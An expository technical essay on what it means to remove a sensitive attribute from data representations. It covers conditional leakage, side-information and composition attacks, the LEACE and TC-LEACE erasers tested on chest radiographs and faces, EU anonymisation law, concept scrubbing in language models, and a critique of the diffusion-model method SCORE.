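If a vector is independent of an attribute, even an observer with unlimited time and data can learn nothing about the attribute from the vector alone. But if she also knows some other fact about the person, the same vector may let her determine the attribute exactly.

### Conditional mutual information

In the example of two signs X₁ and X₂ whose product is Z, releasing only X₁ removes Z strictly, but an observer who knows X₂ still recovers it. Conditional mutual information measures what X' adds for someone who already has the side information W:

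I(X';Z|W) = H(Z|W) − H(Z|X',W)

Here W is X₂, which is also independent of Z, so H(Z|W) is 1 bit. H(Z|X',W) is 0, so the conditional leakage is 1 bit.

Side information can unlock only as much as it contains. By the chain rule,

I(X';Z|W) ≤ I(X';Z) + H(W)

so after strict removal, knowing one yes-or-no fact about each person unlocks at most 1 bit. That is still enough to reveal a yes-or-no attribute completely.

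Side information can also reduce a leak to zero. In the earlier population, a label is A for 90% of women and 10% of men. If the released vector is just this label, it carries 0.53 bits about gender. But it adds no information about gender for a recipient who already knows everyone's label, so I(X';Z|Y) is 0.

*Conditional probing* defines the same quantity for a limited class of observers, as H_V(Z|W) − H_V(Z|W,X'). To estimate it, an auditor trains one probe on the side information W joined to the vector X' and another on W joined to zeros, then compares their losses. Probing X' and W separately and subtracting the results can underestimate the quantity, because any information about Z that W supplies and X' lacks lowers the difference. For parts of speech in the second layer of the language model ELMo, with the word's own embedding as side information, subtraction gave 0.16 bits and the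 joint method gave 0.20.

The joint method can still miss a leak if the probe is too simple. A linear probe given both X₁ and X₂ recovers nothing, but fitting a separate linear probe for each value of X₂ recovers the whole bit.

### Facts that are harmless on their own

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody with access to a statistical database should be able to learn anything about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that a useful database can't meet this standard in general. In the paper's example, a database gives the average heights of women by nationality, and an observer knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The observer can work out her exact height by combining this fact with the database,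 but would learn little about her height from the fact alone.

Dwork and Naor's proof uses any useful release as a decryption key. A useful release gives readers answers they could not have guessed beforehand. Someone who knows those answers can extract nearly random bits from them and use these as a one-time pad to encrypt a secret about a person. The encrypted secret is useless by itself, but anyone who also has the release can decrypt it. The product example has this form, with the released X₁ as the key and X₂ as the encrypted Z. Dwork and Naor admit that their adversary is "arguably contrived", but conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". A claim that an attribute has been removed must therefore specify what else the observer may know.

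Side information can also come from ordinary sources, such as a second release about the same people. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagine two hospitals that each publish patient records in groups, so that nobody can tell which record in a group belongs to whom. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode and that she visited both hospitals. Four records at the first hospital and six at the second could be hers. AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so the employer learns her diagnosis.

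Differential privacy resists such attacks. It requires that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any published result. Ganta and colleagues prove that two relaxed versions also withstand arbitrary side information. But differential privacy limits only what people reveal by contributing their data, so an observer can still learn a pattern in the population and apply it to someone whose other attributes she knows.

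### Imputation

Imputation means predicting a missing attribute from a person's other attributes. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared it with attacks that also query a model trained on that person's record. On census data, imputation predicted gender with 59% accuracy and race with 82%. The best attack with only query access to the model reached 64% and 83%. Always guessing the most common value gave 52% and 78%. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that such attacks mostly do imputation.

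How much a model adds depends on what the attacker already knows. Jayaraman and Evans also built an attack that reads the model's neurons, and compared it with imputation on the 100 hospital patients each method most confidently identified as Hispanic. When the attacker had 5,000 other records to learn from, imputation was right about 62% of its picks and the attack about 64%. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%.

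He and colleagues apply this distinction to erased vectors that a custodian shares for an authorised task. The recipient is entitled to the task label Y, so Y is the side information. Imputation is what can be inferred about Z from Y alone, and conditional leakage is what X' adds about Z among people with the same label.

For a yes-or-no label and attribute, they measure the association by β, the share of people with Z = 1 who have Y = 1, minus the same share among people with Z = 0. If an observer scores people by Y alone, a random pair with different Z is in the right order, counting ties as half, with probability

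AUC = 1/2 + |β|/2

When β is negative, she reverses the score. In the example with labels A and B, β is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the label alone predicts gender with an AUC of 0.9. He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling. If X' is independent of Z among people with the same label, no observer's AUC can exceed the ceiling, so a higher AUC proves conditional leakage, though a lower one doesn't rule it out.

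Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that if every label is possible for every input, as with noisy labelling, a useful representation X' always reveals something beyond its label Y. If X' carries more than γ bits about Y, there is some attribute that an observer who knows Y can guess correctly more than 2^γ times as often once she also has X'. That attribute may be obscure, so the theorem doesn't rule out protecting a particular one, such as gender.

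### Two guarantees that conflict

LEACE gives the two attribute groups equal means over the whole population, which He and colleagues call global linear guardedness. Task-conditional linear guardedness requires the two groups to have equal means among people with the same label. They prove that if the label and the attribute are associated, any erased vector that meets both conditions has the same mean for both labels, which makes it useless for linear prediction of the label.

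Suppose a linear score averages g₁ among people with Y = 1 and g₀ among people with Y = 0, whatever their Z. If a share π of a group has Y = 1, the group's average score is g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀). If the two attribute groups' shares differ by β, their average scores differ by β(g₁ − g₀). Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so if β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀.

In the earlier table of women and men, the eraser keeps both the global guarantee and the task signal. Both groups have mean 0, but within each label the women are eight units below the men (women at +1 and men at +9 for label A, women at −9 and men at −1 for label B). An observer who learns the label can shift the cut-off for each label and identify everyone's gender with a linear score.

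Strict removal conflicts with conditional protection in the same way. He and colleagues prove that if X' is independent of an attribute associated with a yes-or-no label, and still carries information about the label, it must leak information about the attribute to someone who knows the label. For example, the earlier scheme that published some labels and marked the rest "unknown" published the labels of ten of the 90 women with label A and all ten of the men with label A. Someone who knows that a person has label A and sees "unknown" can be certain that the person is a woman. The scheme's output carries no information about gender by itself, but it carries 0.27 bits for someone who knows the labels.

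He et al. therefore propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), an eraser with the conditional target. It computes the covariance between the vectors and Z separately for each label, then removes both resulting directions in whitened coordinates, where LEACE removes one. The custodian needs records with both Y and Z to fit it, but can then apply the same map to every vector without knowing its label. By design, TC-LEACE leaves the part of the association that runs through the label, so it lacks the global guarantee.

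### Chest tubes and faces

He and colleagues tested both erasers on RAD-DINO vectors of 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Among images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. β is therefore 0.77 and the imputation ceiling is 0.886.

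They fitted the erasers on some patients, trained attackers on others and tested on a third set. The attacker was the better of a linear classifier and a neural network with two hidden layers, chosen on separate validation data. The table gives AUCs:

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
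| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the release would pass two common audits. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the records used for fitting, and the attack that used only the vector scored below the imputation ceiling. But among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771.

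LEACE also made the vectors much less useful to a linear classifier. Most of that loss was in comparisons between images with a tube and images without one. Since most patients with tubes have a pneumothorax, giving the two groups equal average scores means lowering the scores of patients with tubes. Treated pneumothoraces, which had been easier to detect than untreated ones, became harder to detect.

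TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of this loss with almost the same conditional leakage. An auditor who looked only at the first row of the table would wrongly rate TC-LEACE as the leakier eraser, because that row includes what the diagnosis already implies about the tube. Neither eraser stopped the neural network from predicting the tube label. Another method, which uses each image's tube label to subtract the difference between the group means, increased the leakage, raising the network's AUC among images with the same diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944.

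For a broader test, He and colleagues used CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces labelled with 40 attributes. They treated one attribute as the task and another as sensitive, chose 100 such pairs in advance, and kept the 85 that had enough images of every combination of the two attributes. The association |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. The vectors came from four image models. After LEACE, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces, depending on the model, and neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. Attackers who also knew the task label scored between 0.860 and 0.900 among faces with the same label.

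Most of these pairs are only weakly associated, so the results mainly show the weakness of a linear guarantee against nonlinear attackers. The conflict between the two targets appears in the most strongly associated third of pairs. In that third, a linear attacker who knew the label reached 0.619 on vectors from the model CLIP, compared with 0.579 over all pairs. TC-LEACE also recovered about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss on comparisons between the two attribute groups. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage was not significant in the planned test, and for the least associated pairs it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one.

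### A different population

Every guarantee so far applies to one joint distribution of vectors and attributes. Suppose a custodian releases X₁ after checking it in a population where X₂ is +1 for half the people, and a customer uses the same eraser in a population where X₂ is +1 for 90% of them. In the customer's population, X₁ agrees with Z 90% of the time and carries 0.53 bits of information about it.

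Merging data from different populations can hide such a leak. If X₂ is +1 for 90% of patients at one hospital and 10% at another of the same size, X₁ is independent of Z in the combined data. But an observer whose side information is the patient's hospital gains 0.53 bits about Z from X₁.

Strict removal and linear guardedness both compare the vectors of one group with those of the other, so a population with more women doesn't break either guarantee if the distribution of vectors within each group stays the same. A change in the distribution within a group can break them. In the table of women and men, the means are equal only because 90% of women and 10% of men have label A. If half of each group had label A, the women's mean would be −4 and the men's +4, and a linear observer could use the difference. A task-conditional guarantee would still hold after this particular change, because it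 only compares people with the same label.

As with LEACE, sampling error weakens TC-LEACE on new records, even when they come from the same population. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE to the same radiographs that they released, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.502 among images without a pneumothorax and 0.483 among those with one. When they fitted it to radiographs from other patients, the attacker scored 0.651 and 0.594. Protection was worse for images without a pneumothorax because only about 100 of those used for fitting showed a tube.

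### Several records of one person

An observer may hold many vectors from the same person, such as the photographs in an album. Suppose that each vector gives a signal that agrees with the person's gender 55.9% of the time, which is a leak of about 0.01 bits, and that the errors are independent. The observer takes a majority vote:

| Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 11 | 66% |
| 101 | 88% |
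| 401 | 99% |

Wu, Issa and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, note that records together leak at most the sum of their separate leaks if they are independent given Z. For 101 vectors, that sum is about 1 bit, and the actual leakage is about 0.6 bits. They also prove that the remaining uncertainty about the attribute shrinks exponentially as records accumulate. In this example, it eventually halves with about every 100 further vectors.

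Real records of one person are rarely independent in this way. If the same feature of someone's face misleads the observer in every photograph, more photographs help less than independent ones would, and exact copies don't help at all. But dependent records can also reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone. If X₁ and X₂ come from two photographs of the same person, the pair leaks 1 bit even though neither leaks anything alone.

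Studies of speech find that several recordings of a speaker reveal more than a single recording does. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) reports that classifiers inferred speakers' attributes better from several utterances than from one, except for gender, which they could predict almost perfectly from one. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026) finds that a speaker becomes easier to recognise as more of their anonymised utterances are combined.

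A tolerance for each record therefore needs a limit on how many records of one person an observer may hold. A custodian who relies on the sum has to keep each photograph's leak below 0.00001 bits to keep the total for 1,000 photographs below 0.01 bits. In the earlier example with 10,000 records, a linear probe appeared to find 0.06 bits by chance, which is 6,000 times the limit for each photograph.

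## Which definition fits which claim of removal

Whoever holds the vectors can start choosing between the two definitions by considering who will use them. An employer who feeds the vectors to one hiring model can list the observers, but a company that publishes them can't. When a researcher claims that a language model doesn't use grammar, the observers are the model's later layers. When she claims only that a layer encodes grammar, she may have no particular observer in mind.

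### Data released to unknown recipients

Nobody controls who downloads a public dataset, and the publisher can't recall the copies. Recipients may collect more labelled records or use a classifier that doesn't exist yet. If the vectors are independent of the attribute, then by the data processing inequality, so is anything a recipient computes from the vectors alone. A publisher who preferred an observer-limited guarantee would have to name a class that contains every recipient's methods, and with a class that large, the two definitions would differ little in practice.

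The usual objections to requiring independence are that it makes the vector too much less useful and that no sample can confirm it. The loss of accuracy can be large. In the population where 90% of women and 10% of men have label A, nobody can predict the label from an independent vector with more than 60% accuracy. A weaker guarantee allows higher accuracy only if it doesn't cover the classifiers that recipients use to predict the label, since an accurate prediction of the label also predicts gender well. For a task closely tied to the attribute, the publisher therefore has to choose between serving the task and removing the attribute, whichever definition she uses. For an unrelated task, independence need not reduce accuracy. She still has to decide how far to guard against recipients with unusual skills, computing power or side information.

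European data protection law uses a test that resembles an observer-limited definition. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts anonymous data, which don't relate to an identifiable person. Under Recital 26, in its preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the controller (the organisation that decides how to use the data) or anyone else. The likely methods correspond to the class V, and the facts people are likely to obtain correspond to the side information W.

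The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case in September 2025, *EDPS v SRB*, under a parallel regulation for EU institutions. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so that linking one to its author required additional information. The court held that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person" (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). A comment could therefore be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte, though only if Deloitte could not undo the pseudonymisation, as Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains.

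However, the judges took the SRB's point of view, rather than the recipient's, when they assessed its duty to tell people who would receive their data. That duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, so it did not depend on whether Deloitte could later identify the people who wrote them. The judges set aside a lower court's ruling in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national data protection authorities, applied the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). An organisation can assess anonymity in two ways. Under the contextual approach, it considers what each relevant recipient could do. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives the example of taking into account one firm's limited technical resources and a data broker's broader means. Under the simplified approach,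 the organisation ignores differences between recipients. This may lead it to treat data as personal when they are anonymous for some recipients, but it gives more confidence that the data are anonymous. The simplified approach amounts to using one large observer class for everyone, which is still weaker than strict removal.

The EDPB also discusses an earlier case about a press release whose intended readers included investigative journalists. The court therefore had to consider what people with above-average research skills could find out. The same reasoning applies to a public release of vectors, because some recipients will be experts in machine learning. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

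The existing definition of personal data still applies, but it may change. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission proposed an amendment in November 2025 under which data would not necessarily be personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the Commission wanted to take pseudonymised data out of the GDPR's scope, which would make it easier for companies to train AI on them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February,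 after which negotiations can begin.

Removing an attribute doesn't make vectors anonymous, because the legal test is whether a person can be identified, not whether something about her can be predicted. A table of average salaries by gender can be anonymous even though it shows gender. A vector that is independent of gender can still match only one person's photograph, which would make it personal data.

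Still, the law suggests a workable rule for open releases. The publisher can aim for independence when building the eraser, then test the result against the most capable likely recipients. At present these would include people who train large neural networks on many labelled records and combine the vectors with other public data. The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically, but she can't withdraw copies that others already hold, so she should also allow for better attacks in future. If a task needs information closely tied to the attribute, she can limit access to known recipients under contract, which gives her some control over the observer class.

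### A fixed downstream model

Suppose an employer uses the erased vectors only as input to one hiring model, g, and other people see only the model's decisions. The relevant leakage is then I(g(X');Z). Any other information about Z in the vectors matters only if someone gains access to them.

Making X' independent of the attribute would be enough, and it would also cover every model that might replace g and everyone who processes its decisions. But enforcing independence may remove information the employer needs for other purposes. If the employer will use only g, checking g's decisions directly is more informative than any probe of X'.

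When g outputs only yes or no, this check needs no limit on the observers. If the model outputs yes equally often for women and men in a random sample of 50,000 each, then with 95% confidence the true rates differ by at most about 0.6 percentage points, so nobody can use the output to guess gender with more than about 50.3% accuracy. For a sample of the same size, the interval of Stefani and colleagues allowed accuracy of up to 73%, because it bounds the mutual information for any joint distribution and converts that bound into a limit on accuracy. The earlier problem with random labels can't arise here, since the output has only two values.

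If g produces a score, other people may apply cut-offs that the employer didn't choose. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality covers all cut-offs at once. If the women's and men's scores in the same sample have matching distributions, then with 95% confidence no cut-off accepts the two groups at rates more than 1.3 percentage points apart. This guarantee suits a score that people use by applying cut-offs, but it doesn't cover someone who looks for patterns in the score's last decimal places.

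Considering only one model doesn't prevent the loss of accuracy on a correlated task, because the 60% limit applies to any model that outputs A equally often for women and men. The benefit to the employer is that X' keeps information that other models can use.

The observer class has to grow if the employer may retrain g or if others will train models on g's output. Let G be the set of models that retraining could produce, and F the set of functions that others may apply to the output. The guarantee then has to cover every composition f(g(x')) with g in G and f in F. If G contains linear classifiers with several labels, these compositions are no longer linear in x', so linear guardedness of the vectors doesn't cover them.

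Even refitting a linear classifier can bring back much of the difference between groups, as it did with the biographies. A claim about a fixed model should therefore name the version the auditor tested, and the employer should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Claims that a model does not use a concept

To study how a language model works, researchers sometimes erase a concept from its hidden states and see how its predictions change. If the predictions get worse, they infer that the model was using the concept. *LEACE* explains why a linear eraser may be enough for this. A model can use a concept only if its hidden states carry information about it. If no observer in V can predict the concept from those states, the model can't use it, provided that V is expressive enough compared with the model. Other studies have found that networks tend to represent features as directions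 in their hidden states. If the concept is stored this way, deleting the right directions should remove it.

Deleting the directions at one layer may not be enough, because later layers could recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the concept before every layer. They fit LEACE to the hidden states that enter the first layer, apply it, run the edited states through that layer, fit a new eraser to the result, and continue to the last layer. They fit the erasers in this order because each edit changes what the later layers receive.

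They used this procedure to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from seven language models. They fitted the erasers to about 4 million tokens and tested on another 4 million, with tags from an automatic tagger. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. They also tried SAL, an older linear eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates. The table shows the loss in bits per byte of text for four of the models (lower is better):

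| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They say SAL has a larger effect because it also damages other useful features, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overstated the role of parts of speech.

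LEACE may overstate it too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the predictor that ignores context. Removing part-of-speech information would not by itself remove information about which tokens are common, so part of the loss probably arises because the layers receive vectors unlike any in training. The random control doesn't measure this damage well because it removes fewer than twenty random directions, which in LLaMA 7B's 4,096-dimensional space usually contain less than 1% of the variation in the vectors. A better control would change the vectors by as much as LEACE does.

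The opposite error is also possible, because a model's layers are nonlinear. In the four-point example with Z = X₁X₂, LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged, since the two groups already have equal means. A layer that can multiply could compute Z and use it to choose between two predictions. Scrubbing would delete any linear trace of Z before the next layer, but the layer that computed Z could already have used it, and the procedure doesn't edit the last layer's output. If scrubbing a concept had no effect, this would show only that the model doesn't need the linearly readable information, since it could still use the concept in a nonlinear form.

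Belrose and colleagues say they don't know whether a network trained under such constraints would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. They also doubt that anyone can hide the concept from a general nonlinear observer without destroying the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose. This is because a representation could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form.

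Independence doesn't settle such claims either, because a model can use a concept even when its output is independent of that concept. Suppose a grammar checker reports whether subject and verb agree in number, and is given sentences in which each is singular or plural with equal chance, independently of the other. It reports an error half the time whether the subject is singular or plural, so its output is independent of the subject's number. But changing the subject from singular to plural reverses the report every time, so the checker clearly uses the subject's number. The dependence appears only when one also knows the verb's number, as with conditional leakage. This example contradicts Belrose and colleagues' view that a model can use a concept only if its output has substantial mutual information with that concept.

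For a claim that the model does not use a concept, the relevant observer is therefore the rest of the model, with its actual weights and other inputs. A researcher can test the claim directly by changing only the concept in the input, if the concept allows that. This is easy for a noun's number and harder for a writer's age. An eraser is useful in the harder cases, but the researcher should report which kind of information it removed and the effect of a control of equal size.

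Erasure and probing can also lead to different conclusions about where a model uses a concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, its predictions hardly changed for layers before the eighth and worsened most at the eleventh. With INLP, which deleted hundreds of directions, the largest effect was at the sixth layer. Linear probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers. So a concept may be easy to read from a layer even if the model hardly needs that layer's linear information about it.

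### Claims about what a representation encodes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that probing should estimate mutual information. Since a probe gives only a lower bound on it, they argued that a researcher should use the best probe available, however complex. They rejected the reasoning of the many researchers who preferred simple probes because they worried that a complex one would learn the task itself and reveal little about the vectors.

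They acknowledged this position's awkward consequence that mutual information can't show what a model has learned or how its layers differ. A vector can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, and the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a language model's hidden states contain exactly as much, at every layer and even before training.

Hewitt and colleagues used V-information in *Conditional probing* because, unlike mutual information, it can rise as a network processes the text. After accounting for the information in a word's own embedding, they found that parts of speech were usable at deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested.

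The weakness of V-information is that someone has to choose V. A linear probe and a small neural network can rank layers differently, and the theory provides no basis for preferring either. The choice is least arbitrary when the model that will use the vectors is known, such as a linear classifier that a hospital trains on them. Otherwise, a researcher can report results for several choices of V.

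The dispute matters less for removal than it may seem, because each definition fits a different claim. "These vectors contain no information about age" concerns mutual information, and an auditor should test it with the best probes she can find. "A linear classifier can't read age from these vectors" concerns V-information. After Sharma linearly erased age from retinal photographs, the second claim was roughly true but the first was false, because a small neural network predicted age as well as before on one set.

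Testing a claim of independence or of linear guardedness requires strong probes, because V-information depends on the best member of V. The two claims differ in which probes can refute them, so a neural network that predicts the attribute refutes independence but not linear guardedness.

One successful probe is enough to support a claim that a representation encodes something, but it doesn't show that the model added the information. The input text may reveal just as much, as it did for the chat model described at the beginning.

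### An equilibrium in a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image from a text prompt by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Developers often want to stop such a model from drawing certain people, objects or styles. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called SCORE and claims that it makes the images statistically independent of the erased concept.

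Let C indicate whether a prompt contains the concept, and let X be the generated image. SCORE trains the image generator against a discriminator, a classifier that tries to infer C from X. Fu and colleagues argue that at equilibrium the discriminator can do no better than chance, so images from the two kinds of prompt have the same distribution and I(C;X) is zero. The argument holds if the discriminator can compute any function and training always finds the best one.

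They trained an ordinary image network as the discriminator. To connect it to the ideal one, they cite a theorem from learning theory and infer that if the network's error on a sample is near 50%, the error of the best possible classifier is probably near 50% too. But the theorem compares a classifier's error on the sample with the same classifier's error on new data, not with the error of better classifiers. With the hundred stripes of women and men, for example, a large sample would confirm that the best single cut is wrong about 49% of the time, but an observer who knows the stripes is never wrong.

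Some of the other theorems are false as stated. One gives an upper bound on the leakage in terms of e, the error of the best possible classifier:

I(C;X) ≤ log(1/(1 − 2e))

If e is zero, the classifier always identifies the concept, so the leakage for a balanced concept is 1 bit, but the formula gives an upper bound of zero. As e approaches one half, the leakage approaches zero, but the formula grows without limit. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which here gives a lower bound on the leakage, not an upper one. A correct upper bound for a balanced concept is 1 − 2e bits. If the best possible classifier is wrong 45% of the time, the leakage is between 0.007 and 0.1 bits. Even the corrected bound requires the error of the best possible classifier, which the experiment didn't measure.

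Another theorem falsely implies, as the product example shows, that images independent of each of several concepts are independent of all of them together. Suppose prompts mention dogs half the time and, independently, cats half the time. A model draws a night scene if the prompt mentions exactly one of the two and a daytime scene otherwise. The scene is independent of whether the prompt mentions dogs and of whether it mentions cats, but it always reveals whether the prompt mentions exactly one.

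A guarantee of independence holds for one distribution of prompts, and a user who writes unusual prompts creates a different one. Fu and colleagues also argue, however, that independence under one distribution protects against any other. In their own tests, prompts designed to get around the erasure still succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 18.5% and 25.7% for two earlier methods. They accept that new paraphrases may still bring back traces of a concept.

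The experiments do support the more modest claim that the model rarely draws the erased concept. After SCORE was applied to the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5, a separate detector recognised the erased concept in 0.4% of the images, compared with 1.2% to 15.2% for five earlier methods. In an experiment on erasing objects, leaving out the adversarial training raised the rate from 0.4% to 8.1%, so the discriminator evidently helped. A low detection rate is more relevant than independence to a developer who wants a model to stop drawing dogs. An image generated from a prompt about walking a dog may show no dog but still reveal something about the prompt by including a lead and a park.

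A discriminator of limited capacity can at most support a claim about its own class. To make that claim, an auditor would fix the generator, train several new discriminators of the same design, and test them on new images. If they all perform near chance, she has evidence that observers can't detect the concept with this design, training procedure and amount of data. To extend the claim to every network of that design, she would also need evidence that the training found the best one.

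### What a claim of removal should state

A reader can check a claim of removal only if it states six things. The observer class determines which attacks would refute the claim. The loss, such as log loss, accuracy or AUC, determines which leaks count, and the tolerance determines how large they may be. The population determines whether the result covers new records or only those used to fit the eraser, and where else it applies. The side information is what the observer may already know, including how many records of one person the observer may hold. The evidence may be a proof, a statistical bound or a list of failed attacks, and these justify different degrees of confidence.

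Suppose a hospital applies TC-LEACE, the task-conditional eraser described earlier, to its chest radiographs and announces: "We have removed all information about chest tubes from these vectors." The experiments of He and colleagues would support this instead:

> "A linear classifier given an image's diagnosis can't detect a chest tube in the vectors released here. In our tests its AUC was within 0.02 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. We fitted the eraser to these radiographs, and the result doesn't extend to new patients, for whom the AUC was as high as 0.65. Other observers can still detect the tube. In a test on new patients, the better of a linear classifier and a small neural network reached an AUC of 0.77 among images with the same diagnosis, and 0.86 without regard to diagnosis. We didn't test observers with several images of one patient."
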